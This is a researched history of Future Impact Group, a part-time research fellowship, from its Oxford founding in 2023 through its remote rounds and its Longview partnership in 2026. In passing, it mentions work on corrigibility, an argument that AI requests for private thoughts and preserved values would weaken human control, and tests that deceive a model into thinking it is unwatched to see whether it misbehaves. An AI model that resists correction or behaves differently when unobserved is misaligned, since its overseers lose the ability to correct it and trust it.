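# Future Impact Group: its founding in Oxford and its growth from 2023 to 2026

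## The founding in 2023 and the first Oxford research groups

Future Impact Group (FIG) places people in part-time research projects, mostly on AI policy, the philosophy of AI safety, and AI sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, such as suffering). An established researcher, called a project lead, proposes each project and supervises its fellows or research associates, who work on it five to ten hours a week. FIG began in Oxford in 2023 as a handful of research groups, each with its own subject, and later became a remote fellowship with recurring application rounds. Its early name was Oxford Future Impact Group, which appears in a grant record from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds projects on the recommendation of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

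### The Oxford setting

Many of FIG's first supervisors came from Oxford institutions close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The most important was the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy, where philosophers and economists worked on the same question. GPI shared an office with the Future of Humanity Institute, part of the same faculty, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an independent charity, according to GPI's job notice *Senior Research Fellow Economics*. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $776,271 for a new office that these three organisations would share with the Forethought Foundation. Two of the first AI policy leads worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford-based research non-profit according to *Markus Anderljung*, Lawfare's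 profile of the centre's head of policy.

Oxford had an unusual number of possible supervisors, but fewer ways for a student to work with them for a few hours a week. The Global Priorities Institute, which closed at the end of July 2025, ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and a predoctoral programme in economics, whose alumni went on to universities such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. These were good routes for people who already leaned towards academic research, but less useful to an undergraduate who wanted to find out during term whether AI policy or moral philosophy suited them.

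FIG's founders, Mehta and Dawes, argue similarly in *Our Vision for FIG* that most jobs on the world's most pressing problems are full-time, in person and in a handful of cities, and that people find it hard to choose among the problems. With part-time research, someone who dislikes a subject loses only some evenings and can try another. In its notice for the AI policy group, FIG promised applicants new skills, a test of fit and "career capital", meaning the experience and contacts that help a person get the next job. It also promised supervisors more people to work on questions they cared about. These are the organiser's own arguments for the programme, and the notices for the first groups don't include applicant numbers that would show how many students agreed.

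### Who founded FIG, and when

Suryansh Mehta is the only founder clearly identified in the record. "In 2023, I set up FIG", Mehta writes on FIG's website, which lists Mehta as co-founder and president. *Suryansh Mehta*, a staff profile from Longview, the philanthropic adviser and grantmaker that later employed Mehta, also credits Mehta with co-founding FIG.

Mehta had a first-class degree in philosophy, politics and economics from Oxford and a master's in economics with distinction. Mehta reports starting out in grantmaking research on cost-effective global health and development, then turning to AI safety around the release of ChatGPT. At the Center for AI Safety, Mehta then helped Dan Hendrycks to write and edit a textbook called *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Mehta also worked on AI risk management as a visiting fellow at GovAI. The first FIG groups covered a similar range, from moral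 philosophy to AI policy, and Mehta describes FIG as a way to help others make the same move into the field.

The title "co-founder" implies at least one other founder. The best evidence of who that was is a remark by Luke Dawes, later FIG's managing director, about being excited to "help found it", but Dawes does not say when that was. The surviving notices for the first two groups list one contact, "Suryansh, the organiser". This is consistent with Mehta doing most of the organising at the start, but it does not rule out a partner who was not named publicly.

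*Suryansh Mehta*, a profile in the business directory The Org, dates the founding to August 2023 and adds that five academic research groups were set up under the Oxford name. Mehta's own statement gives only the year. August is plausible, since it would have left about two months to find supervisors before Oxford's teaching year began in October, but the directory entry is second-hand and is the only source for both the month and the number of groups.

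FIG's documented ties to effective altruism are through its supervisors and funders, not through the student society Effective Altruism Oxford. Mehta and Dawes do not mention the society in their account of FIG, and neither Longview nor The Org connects Mehta with it.

### Oxford Global Priorities Research

The recruitment notice for Oxford Global Priorities Research (OxGPR) gives the most detailed account of how an early group worked. Its organisers described an interdisciplinary team doing foundational research on how decision makers and institutions can best improve the world, including which populations matter morally and how to benefit them. Each term, a member would spend five to ten hours a week on one short, well-defined project in a team of two to five. Teams would meet weekly over meals to work side by side and resolve questions.

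An Oxford term has eight weeks of teaching. If the work kept to those weeks, each member contributed 40 to 80 hours, equivalent to one to two weeks of full-time work, and a team of five contributed at most 400. That is enough for a literature review or a pilot survey, and perhaps for a section of somebody else's paper, but it is not much for foundational research. The organisers still wanted members to own their work, and expected most of them, particularly those with relevant expertise, to do "mini-projects rather than RA-type [research assistant] work". The results would then have depended heavily on how narrowly the leads had defined the question beforehand.

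The two leads were Julian Jamison and Tomi Francis. Jamison, a professor of economics at Exeter University on secondment to GPI, had consulted for organisations including NASA and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Francis, a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at GPI, worked mostly on normative ethics and decision theory. Each offered two projects, of which only the titles survive.

Jamison's were "Animal Welfare from First Principles" and "Empirical Approach to Population Ethics". Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist, such as whether a very large population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small and flourishing one. Philosophers usually argue about such cases by inventing examples and consulting their own judgments. An empirical approach would presumably involve collecting many people's judgments,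 or studying their choices, and deciding how much weight that evidence deserves.

Francis's "Future Generations and the Non-Identity Problem" took up a puzzle that Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, made famous. Suppose a government chooses to deplete a natural resource, and the choice changes daily life so much that different couples meet and different children are born. Two centuries later, people live worse lives than others would have lived under a policy of conservation. Yet none of them can complain that the choice made them worse off, because they would not have existed under the other policy. Anyone who thinks the choice was wrong has to explain how it could be wrong without harming any particular person.

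The remaining project, "Partial Aggregation and the Far Future", connected the debates about aggregation and the far future. A full aggregationist adds up benefits and harms across people without limit, so enough mild headaches outweigh one death. A partial aggregationist adds up claims only when they are close enough in size to the competing claim, so many broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. The argument for prioritizing the far future often depends on adding up very small chances of benefit over an enormous number of people not yet born. If each of those people has only a tiny claim, partial aggregation may rule out adding up their claims. The students' project was close to their supervisor Francis's main research question at the time, which was how strong our moral reasons are to improve the long-term future.

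### Oxford Group on AI Policy

Mehta reused most of the OxGPR description for the Oxford Group on AI Policy (OxGAP), including the hours, the team size and the hope that members would take ownership of their projects. The group was to study how governments should respond to AI, including the effect of advanced systems on economic growth and the standards or regulations that might reduce harm. Mehta did not mention terms or shared meals in the notice.

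Its three leads were earlier in their careers than Jamison. Claire Dennis, a research scholar at GovAI, had been a US diplomat and a consultant in the executive office of the UN Secretary-General. Ben Bucknall, also a research scholar at GovAI, had a background in mathematics and computational science. Konstantin Pilz was a master's student in security studies at Georgetown University in Washington, and had been a research assistant at GovAI, working on data centres and their role in AI policy. Because Pilz was enrolled in Washington, the Oxford group probably did some of its supervision remotely, well before FIG made this its standard format.

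The leads offered six projects between them:

| Lead | Projects |
|---|---|
| Ben Bucknall | Structured access for auditing and evaluation; secure information facilities for AI |
| Claire Dennis | A UN agency for AI; AI-driven development and the scaling of compute infrastructure; concentration of power and the "techno-polar" world order |
| Konstantin Pilz | Using advanced AI models to defend against the proliferation of weaker ones |

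Bucknall's two projects look like parts of one problem. An outside auditor who can only type questions into a finished product learns little about how the model works, while a developer who hands over the whole model risks theft or misuse. Structured access falls between the two, giving the auditor deeper access under controlled conditions. The second project's title comes from the secure rooms where governments let cleared staff read classified material. In AI, the obvious use for such a room would be to let inspectors examine a model that never leaves the building. Bucknall had already worked on the access that researchers need to study and evaluate AI systems.

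Dennis's projects reflected her career in diplomacy. One concerned a possible UN agency for AI, another the computing infrastructure behind AI-driven development, and the last the prospect of technology companies holding the kind of power that has belonged to states. Pilz was then studying the effects of more efficient computation. As efficiency improves, a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach, so more people can build or run a model that only a few companies could once afford. The leading companies benefit from the same efficiency and will usually have stronger models. Pilz's project was about whether those stronger models could protect society against misuse of the weaker ones, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers find them.

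The organisers warned that the list might change and that other leads might join, so it shows the projects on offer rather than completed work. The actual headcount is missing, but at two to five people per project, OxGPR's four projects had room for 8 to 20 members and OxGAP's six for 12 to 30. That gives a rough total of 20 to 50 places, if every project ran once with a single team.

### The other groups, and the dates

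A third group, Oxford Philosophy for Safe AI (OxPSAI), also drew on the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). Brad Saad, a senior research fellow at GPI, led its open projects. He had worked on consciousness and mental causation and had moved towards digital minds (AI sentience), catastrophic risks and the long-term future. Adam Bales, Elliott Thornley and Andreas Mogensen, who was also on GPI's staff, led other projects that were under way but closed to new applicants. Of the groups, OxPSAI most clearly influenced what came after, since FIG kept "Philosophy for Safe AI" as the name of one of its two main areas.

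That leaves two of the five groups in The Org's count unnamed. The best guess for one is global health or development. Mehta and Dawes write that FIG's early work ranged "from digital minds to global health", and a small grant for a researcher on global development, discussed below, is also evidence for this. There is no similar evidence about the fifth group.

The three group notices are undated but probably come from the academic year 2023–24. They list Jamison, Francis and Saad as current members of GPI, so they predate its closure in July 2025. Thornley was a FIG project lead by spring 2024. By autumn 2024 FIG was recruiting for a single fellowship across all its subjects, so it is unlikely to have issued a separate notice for each Oxford group after that.

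The first participants' work is known only in outline. In its call for that later fellowship, Future Impact Group (FIG) credited past participants with blog posts for think tanks, co-authored papers under consideration but not yet accepted at NeurIPS and ICML (two leading machine learning conferences), and confidential memos to support meetings with American, European and Chinese cloud computing providers. FIG named no papers or authors and gave no totals.

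### Money and recruitment

OxGPR offered limited funding, on request, to applicants who could not otherwise take part. The source of this funding is unknown. The only specific payment on record from these months is a $4,674 grant for a lead researcher on global development, dated January 2024. It appears in a wiki's copy of the *Grants Database* published by EA Funds, a group of effective altruist grantmaking funds. The grant came from the group's Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that apply the principles of effective altruism by improving their access to "talent, capital, and knowledge" (EA Funds, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*).

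The EA Infrastructure Fund's own payout report does not confirm the grant. In its table of awards from June 2023 to March 2024, the only one for January 2024 is $9,218 for a conference in Sweden, and no entry is for $4,674 or names FIG. The table also gives the purposes of anonymous grants, and none of them fits. The fund was willing to pay for training in Oxford, since in September 2023 it gave Oliver Hayman $16,709 to run a small machine learning course there for AI safety researchers. The table is an imperfect check because it is in an appendix of "other grants" and the fund warned that some amounts might be wrong. The payment may well be real but is unconfirmed, and it would have covered only a small part of one person's work for a year.

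FIG probably also recruited through the Oxford Mathematical Institute's student bulletin. On 17 February 2024, the bulletin ran a notice inviting readers to join research groups under "Oxford academics, professional researchers, and governmental practitioners" (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2024). The notice does not name the organiser, but this description fits FIG's leads, who included Dennis, a former government official, and the notice also used FIG's term "project leads". The bulletin's editor added that the item was running again because a couple of readers had signed up before. If the groups were FIG's, their recruitment reached beyond philosophy and politics students and had been going on for some time by February.

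### The Spring 2024 Research Residency

FIG also held an event called the Spring 2024 Research Residency. The evidence is a photograph in FIG's *Our Fellowship*, captioned as showing Elliott Thornley, "a FIG project lead", watching a presentation there. The caption does not include the presenter's name or the event's location, length or attendance. Another photograph on FIG's website shows a participant, Yuqi Liang, presenting his work on global priorities, but FIG does not name the occasion, so it is unclear whether he spoke at the residency.

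## The change to a remote fellowship, autumn 2024 and spring 2025

By September 2024 FIG had replaced its separate Oxford groups with one fellowship and a single application process for every subject. No announcement gives a date for the change, but the earliest combined round on record closed on 28 September 2024, so FIG most likely reorganised that summer.

The new format addressed a complaint by Mehta and Dawes that most jobs in the field are full-time and tied to a few cities. They believe that many talented people would do this kind of research if it were part-time and remote. The Oxford groups were already part-time, but Oxford is one of those few cities, and each team met weekly over a meal, so only people who lived nearby could join. Going remote therefore affected who could take part more than the work itself.

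FIG tried to replace some of what the weekly meals had provided. According to FIG, fellows could join coworking sessions, research sprints, talks by guest speakers, and opening and closing events, and could get career guidance or help with a struggling project. The fellowship also lasted 12 weeks, so a fellow working the usual hours would put in 60 to 120 hours, 50% more than in an Oxford term. FIG gives no completion figures for either format, so it is unclear whether fellows who never met their team in person were as likely to finish.

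Around the same time, FIG narrowed its range of subjects. Mehta and Dawes wanted to concentrate on AI Policy and Philosophy for Safe AI, which they thought "could have an outsized effect on the long-term future". This left out global health and development, along with most of what Oxford Global Priorities Research had studied, such as animal welfare and population ethics. AI sentience stayed as part of Philosophy for Safe AI. It had become a separate track by the following round, which was advertised in *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism website.

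Mehta and Dawes don't compare AI with the subjects they gave up. Some of their reasons for switching to AI were probably practical. Mehta had already moved from global health to AI, several of the Oxford philosophers were moving towards AI too, and FIG's main known grant from this period came from a funding programme for global catastrophic risks.

### The autumn 2024 round

Future Impact Group advertised the round on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's online discussion board, and named seven organisations as sources of project leads. GPI and GovAI had supplied leads to the Oxford groups. The other five were the AI company Google DeepMind; METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do; the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists; the grantmaker Polaris Ventures; and the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small research organisation. Few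 of these project leads could have come to a weekly meal in Oxford, so the remote format also gave FIG more supervisors to choose from.

The DeepMind researchers offered projects on the social effects of AI, the limits of interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers more easily. METR staff and former OpenAI contractors covered tests of AI systems and ways to verify how others use their computing power. People from GovAI and the Safe AI Forum's dialogues covered international governance, labour markets and British policy.

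The philosophical projects, from GPI, Polaris and the Center for Reducing Suffering, were more mixed in subject. Two were about AI itself, one on digital sentience and one on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The other themes were ideological fanaticism and suffering risks, possible futures with suffering on an enormous scale. Neither theme had its own project in spring 2025, and the leads' affiliations no longer included Polaris or the Center for Reducing Suffering. FIG therefore seems to have narrowed its subjects in stages.

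The announcement gives the day and month of the deadline but not the year. A copy of Future Impact Group's post was online by 7 November 2024, which rules out any later year. The year 2023 is very unlikely, because FIG had only just started and could hardly have had alumni with job offers by that September.

Those job offers were FIG's most impressive claim. It told applicants that alumni had received offers from OpenAI, GovAI and "the UK's AI Policy Team", as well as producing the blog posts, conference papers and confidential memos already described. None of this can be matched to a named person or document. That is understandable for the memos. The papers should be easier to check, but FIG gave no titles, and part of the claim doesn't fit ICML's schedule. ICML held its 2024 conference in July and did not take submissions for the next one until January, so it had no papers under consideration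 in September. FIG may have reused a sentence from the spring.

Even if every offer was real, FIG's contribution would be hard to determine. Project leads choose people who already look promising, and some of those people would have received offers anyway. FIG also did not give the number of alumni, so the three named employers could have made offers to a large share of them or a very small one.

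### Luke Dawes, Suryansh Mehta and the Open Philanthropy grant

Luke Dawes ran the fellowship as managing director. At BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, he had taught AI governance to professionals from the UN, the EU, NATO and the British government. At the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, he had supported research on Britain's response to AI risks. Before that he was a diplomat at the Australian embassy in Tehran. *Luke Dawes*, a contributor profile from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, independently confirms the posting and adds that he worked on consular, North Asian and Pacific matters.

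Dawes's joining date is not in the public record. He has said that he helped to found FIG, but he also describes his career "before joining FIG", which suggests that the organisation already existed. His title doesn't include "co-founder", while Mehta's does. Most likely, Mehta started the Oxford groups in 2023 and Dawes came later and helped build the fellowship, in which case Mehta's original co-founder is still unidentified. Dawes had certainly joined by the time he and Mehta wrote their joint statement, but the statement is also undated.

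Mehta became president of FIG, and by spring 2025 he was also content director at Longview Philanthropy. In the spring round he used the fellowship to recruit for Longview, offering work writing short confidential memos for its wealthy donors at £30 to £50 an hour, with a chance of a full-time job. FIG disclosed both positions in the listing.

The main known grant from this period was $219,133 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for a research mentorship programme on "AI safety, AI policy, and other areas". Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, a page about a grant to another organisation, lists the amount and purpose under related grants, and Good Ventures gives the same details. The grant was probably made in December 2024, but neither funder's page gives the month or year.

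The sum was about 47 times the unconfirmed $4,674 payment from January 2024, and large enough to pay staff. It was modest for the funder, which gave FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, $1.8 million over two years for events and other programmes. If the December date is right, the money came after FIG had recruited for the autumn round and about two months before applications opened for the next one. How FIG paid for the autumn recruitment is unknown.

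### The spring 2025 round

FIG accepted applications from 13 February to 8 March 2025. It considered them as they came in and offered extensions on request. In late March, FIG and the project lead would both interview their shortlisted candidates. Decisions followed in April, and the 12 weeks began that month.

The AI policy list from Future Impact Group had 15 projects, and the philosophy list from Future Impact Group had 16.

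| Track | Sub-heading | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy | Economics & Society | 3 | Measuring economic growth when AI systems do more of the consuming and investing |
| AI Policy | National & International Policy | 7 | A plan for the US executive branch; delays in releasing AI models in the UK and EU |
| AI Policy | Writing & Journalism | 3 | Memos for Google DeepMind; memos for Longview's donors |
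| AI Policy | Miscellaneous | 2 | Lessons from the regulation of algorithmic trading |
| Philosophy for Safe AI | Philosophical Fundamentals of AI Safety | 9 | Decision theory for designing AI agents; telling threats from offers |
| Philosophy for Safe AI | AI Sentience | 7 | A model for estimating the probability that an AI system is conscious |

These 31 listings varied too much to be counted as 31 fellows. METR's entry was closer to a job advertisement. METR wanted machine learning researchers with several first-author papers or years of experience at a leading AI company, and was "primarily excited to offer full-time roles". Andreas Mogensen of GPI addressed his listing to academics and doctoral students who might become co-authors. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind expected to take several fellows for one listing, and the Safe AI Forum's leads wanted people who would work in a small team.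 Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr-University Bochum, put ten possible topics under a single heading. Some leads may also have found nobody suitable.

FIG doesn't say how many applicants or fellows there were in either round. If each listing other than METR's took one fellow, spring 2025 would have had 30. That is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the true figure could be well above or below it. There is no count of projects for autumn 2024.

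Some project timetables also conflicted with FIG's application schedule. Rob Trager of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the university, expected to publish a research agenda on AI risk management in April, the month in which FIG planned to tell applicants whether they had a place. Trager and a colleague expected their project on open-source AI to begin at the end of February, before applications had closed. FIG might have placed early applicants sooner, but some leads seem to have been advertising work they would have done on their own schedule anyway.

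The remote format meant that distance no longer kept applicants out, but many leads wanted considerable experience. Lewis Hammond, co-director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, ideally wanted postgraduates for all five of his projects, though he would consider talented undergraduates near the end of their degrees. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University wanted a philosopher who could work as a collaborator with little direction. Beginners trying to find out whether the subject suited them therefore had fewer projects to choose from than the length of the lists suggests.

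### What a place could involve

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at GPI, offered something close to a traditional research assistantship. His subject was moral status, which determines how others ought to treat a being. Philosophers have long argued about whether having desires, making plans or reflecting on one's own values gives a being a stronger claim to consideration. The fellow would search that literature for ideas that might apply to future AI systems and write a summary of 8 to 15 pages within the 12 weeks. The literature was too large to cover in that time, so the fellow would need to choose carefully what to read. Butlin would use the results in his own research, and exceptional work might lead to a joint paper. He also raised the possibility of further collaboration in the second half of 2025, though GPI closed at the end of July.

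Krier's fellows would write memos of two to four pages on whatever question he sent them, such as the rules for government purchases of AI in one country or the market's reaction to a new model. Each memo would usually be due within two to seven days, and Krier expected about two a week. At the standard five to ten hours a week, fellows would have two and a half to five hours to research and write each one. Over 12 weeks, a fellow would produce around 24 memos, or 48 to 96 pages. Google DeepMind would pay for the work. Fellows needed the right to work where they lived and had to be able to respond during British business hours.

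The Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's organisation, wanted at least 15 hours a week for technical research. Over 12 weeks, that came to at least 180 hours, one and a half times the usual maximum. Applicants needed to have taken several courses in deep learning and co-authored a conference paper, ideally at a leading conference. Hendrycks wrote that such work usually led to a paper at a top venue. The listing was for the centre's general research stream, so applicants could not know in advance which question they would work on.

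These places shared an application form but had little else in common. Someone working with Krier would quickly learn whether they could do policy work under pressure, and someone working with Butlin would learn whether they enjoyed reading philosophy for weeks. The centre's place was more useful to someone who had already chosen machine learning and wanted another publication. Most fellows were probably unpaid. Besides METR's full-time jobs, only Krier's and Mehta's places definitely came with pay, though a third lead, Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind, said that his "may be funded".

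Supervision was just as uneven. Brad Saad of GPI planned a weekly meeting where his group would present progress and comment on each other's work. Fellows doing independent research under GovAI's Markus Anderljung would mostly get written comments about once a fortnight, or around six times in the whole fellowship.

### Work that came out of the spring round

At least two papers can be linked to listings from spring 2025, which is better evidence than we have for the autumn. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) is the clearest case, because it gives Valen Tagliabue's affiliation as FIG fellow, spring 2025. One of Dung's ten topics had been how to measure what makes an AI system's life go better or worse, assuming that it has wellbeing. He had expected a fellow to spend two months on the literature and begin writing in the third. The paper went online on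 7 September 2025, about five months after the round began, and included original experiments.

Tagliabue and Dung first asked several of Anthropic's models, hundreds of times, what they would most like to talk about. They then built a virtual environment of four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. The model toured all four rooms and could then move freely between them. Later, the researchers added costs and rewards to see whether its choices changed. In a second experiment, they gave models a wellbeing questionnaire designed for people and altered the prompts without changing their meaning.

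The models' stated preferences generally matched their choices in the rooms, though more closely for some models than for others. Their questionnaire answers changed when the prompts changed. Tagliabue and Dung argue that when two independent measures agree, they are more likely to be measuring the same real thing. That is sensible, but these measures may not be independent enough. Training could lead a model both to talk about philosophy and to choose it, even if doing so didn't make the model better off. Tagliabue and Dung are also uncertain whether their methods measure welfare.

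The other paper, *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025), has the same title as one of Hammond's listings, and both leads advertised for that project, Hammond and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, are co-authors. It is about the unequal power that people may gain from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Hammond had called the project "relatively under-specified" and worried about a world in which stronger agents exploit weaker ones. The finished paper has a more definite framework, which separates whether people can use an agent at all from how good their agents are and how many they can run. Sharp and colleagues also argue, more hopefully, that cheap and widely available agents could reduce existing inequalities, for example by helping people claim public benefits.

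The authors thank FIG for its support but do not identify anyone as a fellow. Matthew Sharp and Omer Bilgin were probably the fellows, since they were the two who were not advertised as leads. Both give Oxford affiliations, as does Hammond, so some of the work from a fellowship designed to reach people elsewhere was still done in Oxford.

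## The winter 2025 round and FIG's work in 2026

### Longer hours and a third track

For the winter 2025 round, which closed to applications on 19 October 2025, FIG asked fellows to work at least eight hours a week for 12 weeks. That made a minimum of 96 hours, up from 60 in the spring. FIG's reason for the increase is not on record, but the spring minimum of five hours a week left little time for research once a fellow had met the project lead and caught up with the rest of the team.

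These details come from two second-hand listings, *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship* and a summary on andpurpose.world, a website about grants and fellowships. They agree on the deadline, hours and length, but the text of the first is AI-generated, and both probably draw on the same announcement. The summary has only the word "Funded" where the grant amount would go, which is weak evidence that FIG had begun to pay its fellows, most of whom had probably been unpaid in the spring. Neither listing includes the number of projects, applicants or fellows.

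The clearest change was that digital sentience had replaced moral philosophy in Future Impact Group's description of its work by the winter. In the spring, the group had listed AI governance, technical AI safety and moral philosophy. AI Sentience now had its own track, covering ethics, welfare and foundational research. Philosophical foundations and technical safety remained in the Philosophy for Safe AI track, and the AI Policy track covered governance, the economy, ethics and society.

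FIG had enough supervisors for a separate sentience track. By early 2026 its sentience mentors came from seven organisations, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, an issue of Digital Minds Newsletter, which covers AI consciousness. These were the University of Oxford, the Australian National University, New York University (NYU), the AI company Anthropic, and the research organisations Eleos, Rethink Priorities and the Sentience Institute. In autumn 2024, the same number of organisations had supplied leads for all of FIG's subjects.

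GPI's closure could have hurt this track badly, since Patrick Butlin and Brad Saad had both worked there, but some of the expertise moved elsewhere. Will, Mitch and colleagues report in *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, a later issue of the same newsletter, that Butlin was senior research lead at Eleos by June 2026. Eleos staff were mentoring several FIG fellows in early 2026, though it is unclear whether Butlin was one of the mentors. The newsletter is not fully independent of FIG, since one of its writers signs as "Bradford" and is presumably Saad.

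### Jeff Sebo's team

The best-documented team in the new track worked with Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who directs NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. FIG fellows and the centre's own collaborators worked together on three connected projects: a research ethics framework for digital minds, the individuation of digital minds, and digital embodiment. An issue of Digital Minds Newsletter published before 20 March 2026 lists all three among the centre's new collaborations. The fellows probably came from the winter round, because the only other round known from around that time was about AI policy.

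Fırat Akova, a philosopher with a doctorate from the University of Warwick, was to develop the ethics framework and comment on the other two projects. Akova had already discussed in *Artificially sentient beings* whether such beings should take part in political decisions, have a right to self-determination in digital worlds and receive protection from discrimination.

The framework was to borrow from the established ethics of research on humans and animals. Research on people normally requires their informed consent. Animals cannot give it, so researchers try to replace them with other methods, use fewer of them and spare them pain. Both approaches are hard to apply to AI, because a model's consent may reflect only its training, and a researcher can easily repeat an experiment on it thousands of times.

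Tagliabue and Dung's experiments from the spring round, with their repeated questions and room of critical letters, are a good test case. They did no harm if the models felt nothing, but if the models could suffer, an ethics committee might reasonably have wanted fewer repetitions or milder letters.

Nobody knows which is true, and the team wanted guidance for researchers, policymakers and institutions before anyone found out. Akova argues for starting early because people recognised the interests of enslaved people, children and animals only after long delays and immense harm, and could make the same mistake with an unfamiliar kind of mind.

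J Bostock raises a serious objection in an essay in Digital Minds Newsletter, arguing that granting AI systems' likely requests, such as privacy for their thoughts and preservation of their values, would take away the tools people need to control them. How far this counts against a research ethics framework depends on the framework's rules. Requiring researchers to justify distressing experiments and keep them short would not hinder safety researchers much, but requiring informed consent could rule out tests in which researchers deceive a model by making it seem that nobody is watching, to see whether it misbehaves.

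The individuation project was about what counts as one digital mind, including cases where minds are connected or form a collective. A single model can hold thousands of conversations at once. If each conversation involves a separate subject, a distressing prompt sent to all of them harms thousands of beings slightly. If all the conversations share one subject, it might suffer thousands of times over, or perhaps just once. Researchers can't apply an ethics framework that limits the number of subjects in an experiment until they know how to count them.

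Asking the model about its identity is of limited help. In interviews before its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified more with particular instances of itself than with all of them together. That might reflect a fact about its identity, or only how people in its training data talk about themselves.

The embodiment project was about whether an AI system could have a body in a meaningful sense without a biological one. This matters because some researchers think consciousness depends on the body. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living systems and that computation alone is not enough. On his view, a robotic or simulated body would not make an AI conscious. But if consciousness instead depends on having a body to control and keep within safe limits, a digital body might be enough.

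It can be hard to tell whether a digital body belongs to the mind attached to it. Will and colleagues describe a simulated fruit fly from the company Eon Systems, which connected a model of the fly's brain to a virtual body that walks and grooms. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston objects that the behaviour comes from the body simulation, not the map of the brain.

The team expected to publish a practical report for the public, but so far only its plans are on record. Sebo's centre also placed two more projects, on legal personhood and economic rights for digital minds, with SPAR, another research mentoring programme. Newcomers to the subject could also apply to Neuromatch, which offered six months of part-time research with a stipend, or to a one-week residential fellowship in Cambridge. FIG had been offering such projects for longer than most of these programmes, but by 2026 it had competition for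 mentors and applicants.

### The round with Yoshua Bengio

The only 2026 round with a known listing closed on 13 February. It centred on Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. He and senior staff at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, offered three policy projects, according to *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, another AI-generated text on the website that carried the winter listing.

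Fellows would work about ten hours a week or more for 12 weeks, for a total of at least 120 hours. In spring 2025, ten hours a week had been the usual maximum. In return, FIG promised reports with Bengio as a co-author, which few earlier leads had offered.

One project was about insurance and liability for AI. If the law makes companies pay for the harm their systems cause, they will want insurance, and an insurer can charge careless companies more. This works well for car accidents because insurers have long records of claims, but it is much harder for a rare AI disaster, which has no such record and could cost more than any insurer could pay.

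Another project was about AI-driven concentration of power, a subject that Claire Dennis had offered to the Oxford Group on AI Policy. Governments and companies have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI systems that do the same work could remove this check. The remaining project was on military AI and its safety risks.

FIG looked for people with backgrounds in areas such as insurance, economics and defence policy, and experience in AI was helpful but not essential. This made the round more open than many of the spring projects to people changing careers, though not necessarily to beginners. It is unclear how much of Bengio's time participants would get. The listing mentions supervision and joint sessions with both FIG and Mila, so Mila's staff may have done most of the weekly work.

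FIG also invited people who did not suit these projects to register for future rounds. It may have taken on more fellows soon afterwards. In June 2026, Will and colleagues wrote that FIG was supporting "a number of ongoing digital sentience fellows". If the winter round followed the spring timetable, its fellows would have finished by about early March, so those still working in June would have either stayed on after their 12 weeks or joined in a later round.

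### The partnership with Longview Philanthropy

In 2026 FIG was also Longview's partner for its Career Development Fellowships, which were part of a call for work on digital minds and were meant for people moving into the field. Longview, where Mehta was content director by spring 2025, also offered project grants through the call, typically of $50,000 to $2 million, and research fellowships for people with doctorates or equivalent experience.

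A Career Development Fellowship funds a fellow for a few months to a year. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, fellows receive a living stipend that depends on the length of the award, local costs and their experience. They may also get computing resources and help with other expenses, and Longview pays for them to attend the annual summit of Sebo's centre in New York. Longview does not give a range for the stipend, but its research fellowships pay $55,000 to $150,000 a year.

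The money can cover a degree, a badly paid internship, independent study or a gap between jobs. Longview expected most successful applicants to be students or people who already had a mentor. It was also interested in exceptional people who wanted to spend the time working out what organisation to start. Its examples of suitable candidates included a diplomat and a communications professional. Applicants had to live in a country where Longview could make grants, and it gave priority to those who could not easily do the work without its money.

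FIG's part was fairly small. Longview wrote that FIG would "facilitate networking opportunities and assist us in the review of applications". Ogar (2026), in *Longview Digital Minds Career Development Fellowships 2026 (Stipend available)*, wrote on 5 June that FIG would "administer" the programme, which suggests a wider role. Longview's own description is the better evidence, though the plan may have changed between June and when Longview wrote the version of the call that it left online after the deadline. Longview does not mention paying FIG for the work.

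The original deadline was 10 July 2026. On 6 July, a Longview employee writing as zdgroff announced in Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) that the deadline had been extended to 24 July, but gave no reason.

| | FIG, winter 2025 | FIG with Bengio, 2026 | Longview career fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 19 October 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
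| Subject | AI policy, philosophy for safe AI, AI sentience | AI policy | Digital minds |
| Who proposes the work | Project lead | Bengio and Mila | Applicant |
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | A few months to a year |
| Weekly hours | 8 or more | About 10 or more | Depends on the applicant's plan |
| Pay | Amount not given | Not given | Living stipend |

The two kinds of fellowship suit people at different stages. FIG gives its fellows a research question and a supervisor, and they can usually keep their job or degree. Longview required applicants to describe in up to 1,000 words how they would spend their time, and preferred them to name their own mentors. Its funding allowed fellows to work on digital minds full-time.

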